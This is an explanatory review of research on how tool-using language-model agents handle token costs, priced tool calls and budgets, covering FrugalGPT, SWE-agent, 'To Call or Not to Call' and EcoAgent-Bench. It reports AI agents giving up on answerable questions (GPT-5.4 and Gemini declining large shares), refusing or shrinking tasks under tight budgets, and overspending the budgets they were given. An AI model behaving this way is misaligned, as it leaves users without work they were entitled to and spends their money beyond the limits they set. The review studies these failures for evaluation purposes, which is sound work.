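# Cost and budget awareness in tool-using language-model agents

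## How agents spend, and what responding to a price would mean

A language-model agent is a language model that works in a loop: it chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again, until it finishes or something stops it. Every pass costs money because the company that serves the model charges for the text going in and coming out. Web searches, queries to paid databases, time on rented computers and many other actions have their own charges. Some agents can also buy things with a user's money. Cost awareness, or budget awareness, means taking these prices and any budget limits into account when choosing what to do next. Nearly all the experiments on cost awareness date from late 2025 and 2026, and most tested models older than the strongest ones available in December 2026, so a result about one model may not hold for its successors.

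### The loop and its bill

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, is a typical example, and *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how it works. The harness, the program around the model, combines the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools into a single prompt. The model reads the prompt as tokens, chunks of a few characters each, and produces more tokens in reply. Tokens are also the unit of billing. If the reply is a message to the user, the run ends. Otherwise it is a tool call, a request for an action outside the model, such as running a shell command or searching for a phrase. The harness carries out the request, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends everything back to the model. One message from a user can lead to hundreds of these rounds.

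"Everything" is literal. The model retains nothing from one call to the next, so the harness has to supply the full history each time. Providers soften the expense with a cache: they keep the processed form of text they have already seen and charge much less for reading it again. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, split the cost of one model call into four parts:

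C = R·r + W·w + U·u + O·o

The capital letters on the right are token counts, and the lowercase letters are prices per token. R is the history the provider reads from its cache, W is new input it writes to the cache, U is new input it does not cache, and O is the model's output.

An agent running on Claude Opus 5.5, for example, might have 100,000 tokens of history when it runs a web search. The search returns 3,000 tokens, and the model writes 500 tokens in response. This example uses the November 2026 rates in Anthropic's *Pricing*.

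| Part of the call | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache reads | 100,000 | $0.20 | $0.020 |
| Cache writes | 3,000 | $5.00 | $0.015 |
| Uncached input | 0 | $4.00 | $0.000 |
| Output | 500 | $20.00 | $0.010 |
| Total | | | $0.045 |

The search has its own fee of $10 per 1,000, or one cent, which brings the step to 5.5 cents. So the posted price of the search is less than a fifth of what the step costs. (Without the cache, the model call alone would come to about 42 cents.)

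The cost of a run also grows faster than the number of calls. Suppose the history starts at 10,000 tokens and each call adds 2,000. Over the next 50 calls, the model re-reads 2.95 million tokens, for 59 cents. Doubling that to 100 calls raises the re-reading 3.7 times, to 10.9 million tokens, for $2.18. Bolin notes that caching makes the computation roughly linear in the length of the conversation, but the provider still charges for each cached token on every call. Park and colleagues found that cache reads rose from 13 percent of the total cost in the shortest benchmark runs to 53 percent in the longest, and from 30 to 73 percent in real users' sessions. Among runs of similar length in tokens, those with more tool calls cost between 1.6 and 26 times as much.

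Small differences in behavior can therefore become large differences in price. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models, among them GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, four times each on 500 real software bugs. The agents used roughly a thousand times as many tokens as a chat about code. For the same model on the same bug, the most expensive of the four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times the tokens of another. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then leveled off, and in the expensive runs the agents more often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly.

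### Early attempts at economy

Before 2025, most efforts to control this spending did not involve the model itself. *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) arranged commercial models in a cascade from cheap to expensive. In its test on financial headlines, a query went first to GPT-J, a small model. A separate scoring program rated the answer from 0 to 1, and the cascade accepted anything above 0.96. Otherwise, the query went to a second model, J1-L, with a threshold of 0.37, and then to GPT-4 if that answer also scored too low. On a fifth of GPT-4's budget, the cascade was 1.5 percent more accurate than GPT-4 alone. *FrugalGPT* is better known for a saving of up to 98 percent at equal accuracy, but *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) explains that this figure comes from a different operating point. An optimizer chose the models and thresholds to fit an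 average budget, and the models in the cascade had no information about it.

Agents were given dollar caps instead, as in *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024), which gave GPT-4 Turbo a set of commands for repairing real software and allowed it $4 per task. If a run went over, the harness submitted whatever edits existed. The agent submitted its work before reaching the cap on 93.0 percent of the tasks it solved, compared with 69.0 percent of all tasks. Like the later token counts, these figures suggest that runs still spending late on often fail.

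Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) argued in *AI Agents That Matter* that evaluations of agents must control for cost, because anyone can raise accuracy by retrying. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, they compared published agents with a simple baseline that re-ran GPT-4 up to five times, with slightly more randomness each time, whenever its code failed the example tests. No published agent they tested was significantly more accurate than this baseline, and one of them, LATS, cost over 50 times as much. *DeltaSelect* (2026), a method for comparing versions of a coding agent, credits this argument and reports a score and a cost for every completed evaluation.

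### What a rational agent would buy

A cap or a cascade controls how much an operator pays, but judging whether the agent itself spends sensibly requires a standard for which tool calls it should have made. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) take this standard from rational choice theory. They run a model on each question twice, first without a tool and then with the tool compulsory, and define the gain from the call as the second score minus the first. If calls are free, the agent should call whenever the gain is positive. If calls have a price, it should call only when the expected gain exceeds that price. If it can make at most K calls, it should use them on the K questions with the largest positive gains.

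Consider five questions and money for two searches. The percentages, invented for illustration, are the chances of a right answer.

| Question | Without a search | With a search | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 90% | −5 |
| B | 30% | 85% | +55 |
| C | 60% | 75% | +15 |
| D | 10% | 15% | +5 |
| E | 50% | 90% | +40 |

Without searching, the agent can expect 2.45 right answers. Two searches raise that to 3.40 if it uses them on B and E, the best choice. If it searches as the questions arrive, it uses both searches on A and B and ends at 2.95. Searching on D and B, where it is least likely to know the answer, does only slightly better, at 3.05, because the answer to D is hard to find even with a search. Question A is in the table because searching can make an answer worse. In one of the tests by Wu, Lee and colleagues, on describing people and things that had come up in real chat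 logs, GPT-OSS-120B gave highly factual answers to 150 of 500 questions without searching. When it was forced to search, 48 of those answers got worse.

A gain in accuracy can't be weighed against a price in cents until someone decides what a right answer is worth, which many experiments never do. If a right answer is worth 10 cents and each search costs one cent, B, E and C are all worth buying if the budget allows. At three cents, C is no longer worth buying. At five cents, only B is, so an agent with money for two searches should leave some of it unspent. An agent that responds to price would drop the least useful searches first as the price rises.

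On the same 500 questions, GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without searching and 0.86 when it had to search every time. When it could choose, it searched on 32 percent of the questions and scored 0.85. The ideal policy would have searched on 39 percent and scored 0.94. The model therefore searched nearly as often as the ideal policy, but often on the wrong questions. Some of the gap is luck, because a model's answers vary from run to run and the ideal policy raises its score by picking the better of two results after seeing both. Wu, Lee and colleagues treat it as an upper bound, not a policy that a working agent could follow.

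Real tasks also differ from a list of separate questions because the value of the next search depends on what the last one found. The full price of a search rises as the history grows, so a search that is worth its price early in a run may not be worth it later. At the cache rate above, re-reading the history costs 0.2 cents per call to the model when the history is 10,000 tokens long and 10 cents when it is 500,000.

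### Compliance and conditioning

Low spending by itself is weak evidence of good judgment, because an agent can stay within any budget by answering all five questions from memory or by replying "I don't know" to each. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tasks in which every action had a price. Of the three models that worked through the benchmark's priced tools, GPT-5.4 had the lowest average cost but the highest cost per solved task. It declined to answer 137 of 294 answerable questions, citing a lack of evidence. A budget can itself cause an agent to give up. According to the documentation for Anthropic's *Task budgets*, a feature that gives some Claude models a token allowance and a running countdown, a model whose allowance is clearly too small for the job may refuse it, drastically reduce its scope or stop early.

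*Budget compliance* means finishing without spending more than the stated budget. *Budget conditioning* means choosing different actions because the price or the budget is different. An agent that always makes exactly one search complies with a budget of two searches or twenty, but it doesn't condition on the budget. An agent that makes eight searches on a budget of five, and four on a budget of two, overspends both times, but it does condition on the budget. A single run can show compliance, but testing for conditioning requires holding the task fixed and comparing runs at different prices or budgets.

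Some published figures for tighter budgets are calculated from runs under a larger budget. *TestEvo-Bench* (2026), which has agents write and update software tests, allows about $3 per task. It reports that Claude Code with Opus 4.7 succeeds at writing new tests 70.6 percent of the time under that limit and 44.2 percent under a $1 limit. *TestEvo-Bench* calculated the second figure from the $3 runs by counting every task that cost more than $1 as a failure. The agent never worked under the $1 limit, so it had no chance to economize. The drop therefore measures the share of tasks it solved for more than $1, and doesn't show what it would have done with a smaller budget.

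### Stated limits and enforced limits

A limit can apply to the agent's own computation or to outside resources it commits, such as a user's money. In both cases, whether to tell the agent about the limit is a separate decision from whether to stop the agent when it reaches the limit. Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, varied the two independently, which gives four combinations. The names in the table are theirs.

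| | Harness enforces the limit | Nothing enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Agent knows the limit | Announced | Info-only |
| Agent does not know the limit | Silent | Baseline |

Comparing the silent condition with the baseline isolates the effect of the cap, and comparing the announced condition with the silent one isolates the effect of telling the agent about it. Even the two unenforced conditions had a hidden safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens, many times the budget under study. In the enforced column, the harness ensures compliance, so compliance is almost no evidence about the agent. Enforcement also makes failures harder to interpret. Nabi and colleagues point out that cost records alone cannot distinguish a run that failed at low cost from one that failed because the cap cut it off.

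Commercial services offer both kinds of limit. Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes an enforced cap in dollars. The platform adds up the cost before each model request and pauses the session once the total reaches the cap. The request that crosses the cap still finishes, so a session with a 50-cent cap may end at 53 cents. Anthropic calls its task budgets, which are stated but not enforced, "a soft hint, not a hard cap." Their countdown includes each token only once, even if the harness resends it. In the 50-call example above, it would register around 100,000 tokens, while the provider would charge for about three million. Nabi and colleagues count the full context at every call, so two "token budgets" of the same size can allow very different amounts of work.

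An agent that doesn't know its limit can reach the cutoff before submitting any work, which is one reason to tell it the limit even when the harness enforces it. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) capped one agent at 120 commands and included the number used so far in each result, because without the count agents tended to use all their commands exploring and submit nothing.

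In the info-only condition, restraint has to come from the agent. An experiment that charges for each web search but lets the agent overspend falls under this condition. The money in these experiments belongs to the user or is fictional. EcoAgent-Bench, for example, charges 18 units for a local keyword search and 520 for paging a human, and the units correspond to no currency. The agent has no money of its own to lose, so if it economizes, that is evidence that it is following an instruction or pursuing a goal that takes cost into account, much as an employee might keep to a travel allowance, but not evidence that it minds the loss.

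## A price on each web search, with nothing enforcing the budget

A direct way to test whether an agent will limit its searches is to set a price for each one, tell the agent its budget, and let searches keep working after the money runs out. Wu, Lee and colleagues did this in *To Call or Not to Call*, with 500 questions and an imaginary $10,000. They had also run every question with no search and with a compulsory one, so they could check whether the agents spent the money where a search helped most.

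### Need and utility

Those two runs each produce a score between 0 and 1. A question has *true need* for a tool if the model's score without the tool falls below an acceptable level. The tool's *true utility* is the gain described in the previous section, and *affordability* is whether that gain justifies the cost of the call.

Need sets the maximum utility of a search. An answer that scores 0.95 without a search can gain at most 0.05 from one. A bad answer has more room to improve, but only improves if the search returns something useful and the model uses it. So need depends only on the model and the question, while utility also depends on the tool.

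The paper's main test, the Entity task, asks for a paragraph about a person, place or thing that came up in real ChatGPT conversations. Of the 500 names, 238 have no Wikipedia page. The model may search Google once per question and gets up to five results, each with a title, a snippet and a link. GPT-4o then breaks the answer into separate claims and checks each one on the web. The score is the share of correct claims, and a score below 0.9 counts as need.

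By this standard, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, needed help with 350 of the 500. Wu and colleagues sort the scores into three bands, with boundaries at 0.1 and 0.9. A compulsory search moved 154 of the 350 answers into a higher band, left 188 in place and moved eight into a lower one. Searching did more damage when the model already had a good answer. Without search, GPT-OSS-120B answered "Sky Blue" by describing the color and scored 1. Google returned pages about Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, and about a women's team in New Jersey. With those results in its prompt, the model wrote about football and scored 0.58.

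### Searching without a price

In the third run, the models chose whether to search, and the prompt gave no price. The last two columns show the policy that picks the better of the two answers in hindsight.

| Model | Never searching | Always searching | Model's own choice | Share searched | Hindsight policy | Share searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 30% | 0.81 | 61% |
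| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 56% | 0.88 | 51% |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 95% | 0.87 | 60% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 100% | 0.83 | 57% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0% | 0.88 | 51% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 92% | 0.85 | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 32% | 0.94 | 39% |

The open models ranged from never searching to always searching, while the best search rates in hindsight were all between 51 and 61 percent. Like GPT-5.5, Qwen3-30B-A3B searched at close to the ideal rate but still fell short of the best score, in its case by 0.08.

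The hindsight rates are probably too high as a target, because they count every gain, however small or lucky. For GPT-OSS-120B, the hindsight policy makes about 305 searches, roughly twice the 154 that moved an answer into a higher band. Skipping a search that would add only 0.02 points isn't much of a mistake, especially if the search costs something. But GPT-OSS-120B did skip some valuable searches, since it would have scored 0.04 higher by searching every time.

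A model's call rate also depends on its harness. An earlier version of the paper tried two ways of passing the conversation to each model. With one, Gemma searched on 462 questions and Mistral on 172, while with the other, neither model searched on any.

GPT-5.5 had more trouble on 314 short factual questions from a public benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. It scored 0.65 with no search and 0.57 when it had to search every time. When it could choose, it searched on 49 percent of the questions, while the hindsight policy would have searched on 11 percent. The answer key may be part of the problem. One question is about the richest billionaire in China, and a current search result can contradict an older answer key. The open models knew much less, so searching every time raised their scores from a range of 0.17 to 0.44 to a range of 0.62 to 0.76. When they could choose, they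 searched on at least 80 percent of the questions.

Wu and colleagues also gave the models a calculator, which is free and always right, and the models overused it too. On school word problems with the small numbers replaced by large ones, Gemma called it on 94 percent of the problems, and its score fell from 0.59 to 0.56. Llama's score fell from 0.18 to 0.02. The calculator's results were correct, but Llama couldn't fit them into its answers, and 219 answers that had been correct became wrong when it had to use the tool. Some of the extra calls look harmless. GPT-5.5 multiplied correctly 99 percent of the time unaided and still used the calculator on 66 percent of the multiplication problems, which raised its accuracy to 100 percent.

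### Ten thousand dollars for 500 questions

For the price experiment, Wu and colleagues expanded the search tool's description to include the price of a search, the total budget of $10,000, how many of the 500 questions the agent had answered, and how many searches it had made. They varied the price from zero to $10,000.

This prompt has two versions. The *explicit* version includes a sentence giving the number of searches the agent has left, and the *implicit* version is identical except that it omits this sentence. If a search costs $50 and the agent has made 120, it has spent $6,000, and the remaining $4,000 will buy 80 more. The explicit prompt gives the model the number 80, which it otherwise has to work out.

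| Price per search | Searches the budget covers | Share of the 500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1,000 | all |
| $20 | 500 | 100% |
| $25 | 400 | 80% |
| $50 | 200 | 40% |
| $100 | 100 | 20% |
| $1,000 | 10 | 2% |
| $10,000 | 1 | 0.2% |

At prices up to $20 per search, the budget covers a search on every question, so it doesn't limit the agent. An agent that searches as often at $15 as at $5 isn't making a mistake, because the prompt gives it no use for leftover money. Above $20, the agent must skip some searches to stay within budget, and at $50 it must answer at least 300 questions from memory. These prices are all unrealistically high. At the one-cent search fee quoted earlier, $10,000 would buy a million searches.

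With the explicit prompt, most of the models searched less as the price rose but still went over budget, so they showed some budget conditioning but little compliance, in the terms of the previous section. Qwen3-30B-A3B stayed closest to the limit, followed by GPT-OSS-120B. Llama and Mistral responded only weakly to the price. Gemma and Qwen3-30B-IT did worst, often exceeding the limit even at prices above $50.

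The models' ranking partly reflects how often each one searched when there was no price. GPT-OSS-120B searched on 30 percent of the questions, or about 150 times, and at that rate it would have stayed within the budget at prices up to about $65 a search. Qwen3-30B-A3B searched on 56 percent and would have stayed within the budget only up to about $35, which makes its result the more impressive of the top two. Gemma's usual 460 searches would cost $23,000 at $50 each, so it had to cut more than half of them to stay within the budget at that price.

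With the implicit prompt, every model failed to keep its searches under control. Wu and colleagues attribute this to poor internal tracking of the budget, but the agents had very little to track. Each question came in a new prompt with up-to-date counts, and no history carried over from earlier questions. The agent had to do one multiplication, one subtraction and one division, and to see that the calculation was worth doing. The experiment therefore measures 500 separate decisions by an agent given accurate counts. It can't show whether an agent would keep track of its spending over one long task, with earlier searches accumulating in the prompt.

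The reply format may have made the models less likely to do the arithmetic. In the prompt printed for Gemma, the model fills in a short form that begins with whether it needs the tool and ends with its reasoning. A model that fills in the form without reasoning first therefore decides before it has calculated anything. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the two models that did best with the explicit prompt, can write out their reasoning before they reply, although a limit of 512 tokens per reply left little room for this. Wu and colleagues don't test this explanation.

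The prompt also has no instruction to stay within the stated budget. Its rules are to search only when outside information is necessary and to answer directly when the answer is known. After the 200th search at $50, the explicit prompt shows that no searches remain, but the next search still works, and an agent that uses it to look up an obscure name is following the rules. A third version of the prompt, with a plain instruction not to overspend, would have helped separate agents that can't keep to a budget from agents that don't treat it as an instruction.

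The models also failed to cut back on 500 questions from real users, and on the Entity task when Perplexity's search replaced Google's. But only the six open models, which have between 3 billion and 120 billion parameters, are named in the budget results. GPT-5.5 took part in the tests that put no price on searches, and how it would have handled the $10,000 is unknown, though Wu, Gong and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's choices in EcoAgent-Bench also depended only weakly on the size of the budget.

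### Which questions got the searches

An agent can keep to 200 searches and still waste them. To measure this, Wu and colleagues borrow a score from research on search engines called *normalized discounted cumulative gain*, or NDCG, which compares a ranked list with the best possible one. They number the questions by how much a search improves the answer, from 1 for the smallest gain to 500 for the largest. Then they list the questions the agent searched on, up to the K searches that the budget allows, and add up

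DCG = Σ r_i / log₂(i + 1), for i from 1 to K

where r_i is the number of the question in place i on the list. The logarithm gives later places less weight. Dividing by the same sum for the ideal list gives the NDCG, which is 1 for a perfect choice.

The five questions from the previous section, ordered from smallest gain to largest, are A, D, C, E, B, so they get scores of 1 to 5 in that order. With a budget for two searches, the ideal list is B and then E, which comes to 5/1 + 4/1.58, or 7.52. An agent that searches on A and then B gets 1/1 + 5/1.58, or 4.15, so its NDCG is 4.15/7.52, or 0.55.

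An agent choosing at random does about as well. On 500 questions, random choices would average about 0.50 with one search, 0.60 with 200 and 0.76 with 400, so the score should rise with the budget even for an agent with no judgment. Wu and colleagues found that the agents' scores instead fell sharply as the budget grew. The agents' choices matched the ideal poorly overall, and the high scores came only at the tightest budgets, where GPT-OSS-120B, Llama and Mistral sometimes did well with a single search.

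*To Call or Not to Call* takes those single-search scores as a sign that the models could identify the question where a search was worth most. That reads too much into the scores, because the agents saw the questions one at a time. With money for only one search, the score depends entirely on the first question an agent chose to look up. A random pick would score above 0.8 one time in five.

The order of the questions matters at larger budgets too. When the agent overspends, Wu and colleagues count only its first K searches. At $50, an agent that searches on 92 percent of the questions makes its 200th search around question 217, so no searches count for the other 283 questions, even where they would have helped. A more careful agent would save searches for later, but it still couldn't match the ideal allocation, which is based on the results of searches on all 500 questions. At most, it could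 search only when a search looks useful enough, and raise that threshold when searches run short.

To do that, a model would need a fair idea of what it doesn't know. Wu and colleagues asked models either whether they knew the answer or whether they needed help, without mentioning the search tool. The replies changed with the wording and only partly matched the models' true need. They didn't reliably match the models' behavior either, since a model would sometimes search after saying it needed no help, or not search after saying it did.

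### A classifier that reads the model's hidden states

A model may know whether it needs a tool and still fail to act on that knowledge. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states, which researchers can train a small program to read. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, found that the hidden states often contain a readable signal of whether the model needs a tool and another of whether it will call one. Most of the mismatches they traced between needing a tool and calling one arose between these two signals, after the model had in some sense registered the need.

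Wu and colleagues base their remedy on this kind of signal. They give the model a question with no tool, take the final layer's hidden state at the last token, and train a small neural network to predict true need from it, leaving the model itself unchanged. They train the network on four fifths of the questions and test it on the rest, repeating this with different splits until every question has been tested. Given a budget of K searches, the program ranks the questions by how likely the model is to need help and allots searches to the top K, excluding any it classifies as not needing one.

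This remedy requires training a separate classifier for each model and task, which means running the model on several hundred questions and grading the answers. It also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial service like GPT-5.5 don't have.

These are the scores on the Entity task when the agent or the classifier could search on at most 20, 40 or 80 percent of the questions. The first number in each cell is for the agent's own choices, and the second is for the classifier's.

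| Model | 20% budget | 40% budget | 80% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.68 / 0.66 | 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.72 / 0.76 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.74 / 0.75 | 0.77 / 0.79 | 0.80 / 0.81 |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.71 / 0.73 | 0.74 / 0.78 | 0.80 / 0.81 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.61 / 0.62 | 0.64 / 0.67 | 0.66 / 0.69 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.70 / 0.73 | 0.70 / 0.75 | 0.70 / 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.63 / 0.66 | 0.67 / 0.71 | 0.77 / 0.77 |

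Averaged over the six models, the classifier is ahead by a little over one hundredth of a point at the 20 percent budget and by three hundredths at the other two. Mistral accounts for much of that lead. It never searched in this test, so any program that searched at all had a good chance of beating it. GPT-OSS-120B's improvement at the 80 percent budget comes with far more searching. The classifier searched on 72 percent of the questions and the agent on 30 percent. At the 20 percent budget, where both made the same number of searches, GPT-OSS-120B chose when to search slightly better than the classifier did.

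The comparison also gives the classifier an advantage unrelated to hidden states, because the classifier ranks all the questions before spending anything, while the agent takes them in order and gets credit only for its first searches. The agent's scores appear to come from the runs without a price, cut off at the limit, because they match those runs exactly wherever the limit was too high to have any effect. An agent that could see all 500 questions and knew its budget might close some of the gap without any classifier.

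The results are clearer where the tool nearly always helps. On the multiplication problems, with the calculator limited to 40 percent of them, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 0.66 when it chose where to use the calculator and 0.82 when the classifier chose. It scored perfectly when it used the calculator on every problem, so the only difficulty under the limit was identifying the problems it would get wrong without the calculator.

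Web search is different, because a good estimate of when the model needs help can mislead. On the questions from real users, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.53 without searching and 0.45 when it had to search every time. The model plainly needed help, but this search tool didn't provide it. When the model chose when to search, it did so on 38 percent of the questions and scored 0.57. The classifier, with no budget limit, searched on 68 percent, and the score dropped to 0.50.

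*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* uses the same kind of signal in another way. Before the model begins to reply, a simple classifier reads the hidden states from all the model's layers. The harness then writes the first sentence of the reply, saying either that the model can solve the problem directly or that it needs a tool, and the model continues from there. An operator can move the classifier's threshold to get fewer or more calls. This method acts on the step where Cheng and colleagues found most of the problems, but it still relies on predicting whether a tool is needed.

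Wu and colleagues tried to predict utility with two classifiers, one that used only the question and one that also used the description of the search tool. Neither was reliable, and adding the description sometimes made the results much worse. On the benchmark of short factual questions, Qwen3-30B-IT searched on 94 percent of them with the first classifier and scored 0.74. With the second, it searched on 5 percent and scored 0.34, barely above its score of 0.31 with no search.

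A search's utility depends on its results, which nobody knows until the search is run. A model's hidden states may well show that it knows what sky blue is, but they can't show that Google will return results about a football club. Describing the tool as a way to find current information doesn't help predict that either.

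## Choosing between cheap and expensive tools

The agents in *To Call or Not to Call* had one tool at one price. Most agents in practical use have several ways to look something up, some far more expensive than others, and often can't tell whether they need an expensive one until they have tried a cheap one. EcoAgent-Bench, which the software company Atlassian published in August 2026, tests how agents choose between them. Wu, Gong and colleagues adapted 304 tasks from public question sets and gave each one a budget and a list of priced actions, both visible to the agent.

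| Action | Price in units |
|---|---|
| Inspect a tool | 4 |
| Search the list of tools | 8 |
| Search local files by keyword | 18 |
| Read a document | 22 |
| Search the web | 70 |
| Hire a deep research agent | 260 |
| Page a human | 520 |

The deep research agent is a single tool that runs repeated searches by itself. Escalation means paying for this agent, a human or a stronger model when something cheaper is available. Which choice is cheaper doesn't depend on the exact prices. Wu, Gong and colleagues randomly changed every price by up to a factor of two, 50,000 times for each type of decision, and whichever of the intended and mistaken routes was cheaper always stayed cheaper.

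### Five families of tasks

| Family | Tasks | Best decision |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation questions | 115 | Pay for deep research |
| Model-upgrade questions | 100 | Pay for a stronger model on half of them |
| Cheap questions | 72 | Stop after a cheap search |
| Stop-loss questions | 10 | Check the evidence, then decline to answer |
| Frozen-information questions | 7 | Pay for a stronger model on four of them |

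Most of the escalation questions come from HotpotQA, a public collection of questions that require facts from more than one document. Wu, Gong and colleagues moved one of the necessary facts to a source that only the research agent can reach. They then confirmed that a script using only cheap tools failed each task and that a script that escalated to the research agent succeeded. The questions meant for cheap tools look similar, but ordinary search results already contain their answers, so deep research adds nothing.

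In the model-upgrade questions, the agent already has all the evidence and chooses between a small model and one that costs eight times as much. A question counts as needing the stronger model if the small one failed it all three times and the stronger one usually got it right. The frozen-information questions involve the same choice, using saved spreadsheets and other attachments. The stop-loss questions rest on a false premise, so searching can't answer them.

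### One question that needs research and one that doesn't

Wu, Gong and colleagues define the value of a run, U, by its total cost C, the budget B, a reward R for a right answer, and a weight λ that sets how much each unit of cost matters:

- U = R − λC if the answer is right and C is within B
- U = −λC if the answer is wrong and C is within B
- U = −∞ if C is more than B

One of two paired examples asks which comics brand a song on a 1977 album refers to (Marvel) and has a budget of 480 units. The other asks who introduced a 14th-century system of musical notation (John Kukuzelis) and has a budget of 90. Suppose R is 1,000 and λ is 1.

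| Policy | Marvel question | Kukuzelis question |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap search only | Costs 82, no answer, U = −82 | Costs 82, right answer, U = 918 |
| Deep research | Costs 322, right answer, U = 678 | Costs 364, right answer but over budget, U = −∞ |

Neither policy works for both questions. On the Marvel question, research costs 240 units more than the cheap search. If a right answer is worth 1,000 units, research is worth using when it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 24 percentage points. If a right answer is worth only 200 units, giving up after the cheap search is better even if research is certain to succeed.

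GPT-5.4 also tried the Marvel question. It spent 228 units searching the local files and the web, then gave up. The remaining 252 units were eight too few for the research agent, the tool it needed, so its mistake was spending too much on web searches before it gave up.

### A score that penalizes one-sided policies

Wu, Gong and colleagues count a task as a strict success if the agent gives the right answer (or declines if there is none), stays within budget, and looks at the evidence where the task requires it. This measure leaves out R and λ, so an agent that passes using 89 of its 90 units scores the same as one that passes using 40.

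A simple average of strict success can be high even for a bad policy. A script that always escalates passes 76.3 percent of the tasks, because expensive choices are affordable on most of them. (The scripts are given the right answer once they reach a step that would reveal it, so their results aren't comparable with those of real agents.) To expose such policies, Wu, Gong and colleagues divide the tasks into two groups. The upgrade group has the 222 escalation, model-upgrade and frozen-information questions, and the save group has the 82 cheap and stop-loss questions. The *economic-consistency score* is the lower of an agent's success rates on the two groups. The script that always escalates passes 100 percent of the upgrade group but only 12 percent of the save group, so it scores 12 percent.

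Economic consistency detects needless research but still misses needless use of an expensive model. In 53 of the 222 upgrade tasks, the small model is good enough, but the budget also covers the stronger one. An agent that always pays for the stronger model can therefore pass them all, as the script did.

### Results for the three agents that saw the prices

Three agents worked through these priced tools, with up to ten turns per task and one run each.

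| Model | Strict success | Upgrade group | Save group | Economic consistency | Average cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 24.0% | 30% | 7% | 7.3% | 207 | about 860 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.4% | 22% | 6% | 6.1% | 268 | about 1,540 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.9% | 4% | 5% | 3.6% | 97 | about 2,490 |

These low figures may still be slightly too high. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers, and a human who regraded 96 of them disagreed on eight, all of which Claude had passed and the human would have failed.

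Sonnet and Gemini often overspent on easy tasks. Sonnet went over budget on 74 percent of the cheap questions and Gemini on 99 percent. A 90-unit budget leaves little room for error because one local search and one web search together cost 88 units, leaving too little to read a document. In a later test with that budget, Gemini spent 116 units on average, so it typically exceeded the limit by a modest amount.

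The agents tended to give up on harder tasks. Gemini declined to answer 59 percent of the 294 answerable questions, and GPT-5.4 declined 47 percent. GPT-5.4 declined 45 of the 115 escalation questions and did not hire the research agent for any of them.

GPT-5.4 scored low on the save group for a different reason. Under a lenient standard, it answered 25 percent of the cheap questions correctly, but it often answered from memory, and strict success requires it to look at the evidence. The utility formula doesn't require this and gives its highest value to a correct answer that costs nothing, even if the answer is a guess from memory that the benchmark's main measure counts as a failure. The benchmark's measure is the better fit for a user who wants a sourced answer.

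### Raising the budget past the price of research

All these results come from a single budget per task. To see whether a larger budget would change GPT-5.4's choices, Wu, Gong and colleagues ran it on the 115 escalation questions with budgets above and below the roughly 322 units that the research route costs.

| Budget | Can the agent afford the research route? | Runs that bought research |
|---|---|---|
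| 202 | No | 0 of 115 |
| 370 | Yes | 1 of 115 |
| 644 | Yes | 3 of 115 |

An ideal agent would have gone from 0 to 115 as soon as the budget reached 370. GPT-5.4 kept its spending down at every budget but barely changed its decision about research, which is close to pure compliance without conditioning.

All three models then worked on the 72 questions that a cheap search can answer, at budgets of 90, 240 and 480. The cheap search is the best choice for these questions at every budget.

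| Model | Average cost at 90 | At 240 | At 480 | Runs that bought research at 90 | At 240 | At 480 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34 | 62 | 90 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 122 | 161 | 191 | 0% | 0% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 116 | 191 | 248 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 19.4% |

All three models spent more as the budget rose. GPT-5.4's average cost nearly tripled, so it responded to the budget in some way, even though a larger budget hardly ever led it to buy research where it was needed. On average, Sonnet and Gemini exceeded the budget when it was 90 units and spent only about half of it when it was 480. They seem to have treated the budget as a rough guide to how much effort to make.

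Some of the extra spending is defensible because unspent units don't improve an agent's strict success. An agent with 480 units might reasonably check its answer with another search. Gemini's spending on the research agent is harder to defend. At the largest budget, Gemini called the research agent on 14 of the 72 questions, at 260 units each, when ordinary search results already contained the answer.

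### GPT-5.4 often used no tools at all

GPT-5.4 made no tool call in 64 to 79 percent of its runs on the escalation questions, not even a local search costing 18 units. The result looks like indifference to the budget, but the model may be reluctant to use tools whatever they cost. If so, its refusal to spend 260 units is weak evidence of how it responds to a budget.

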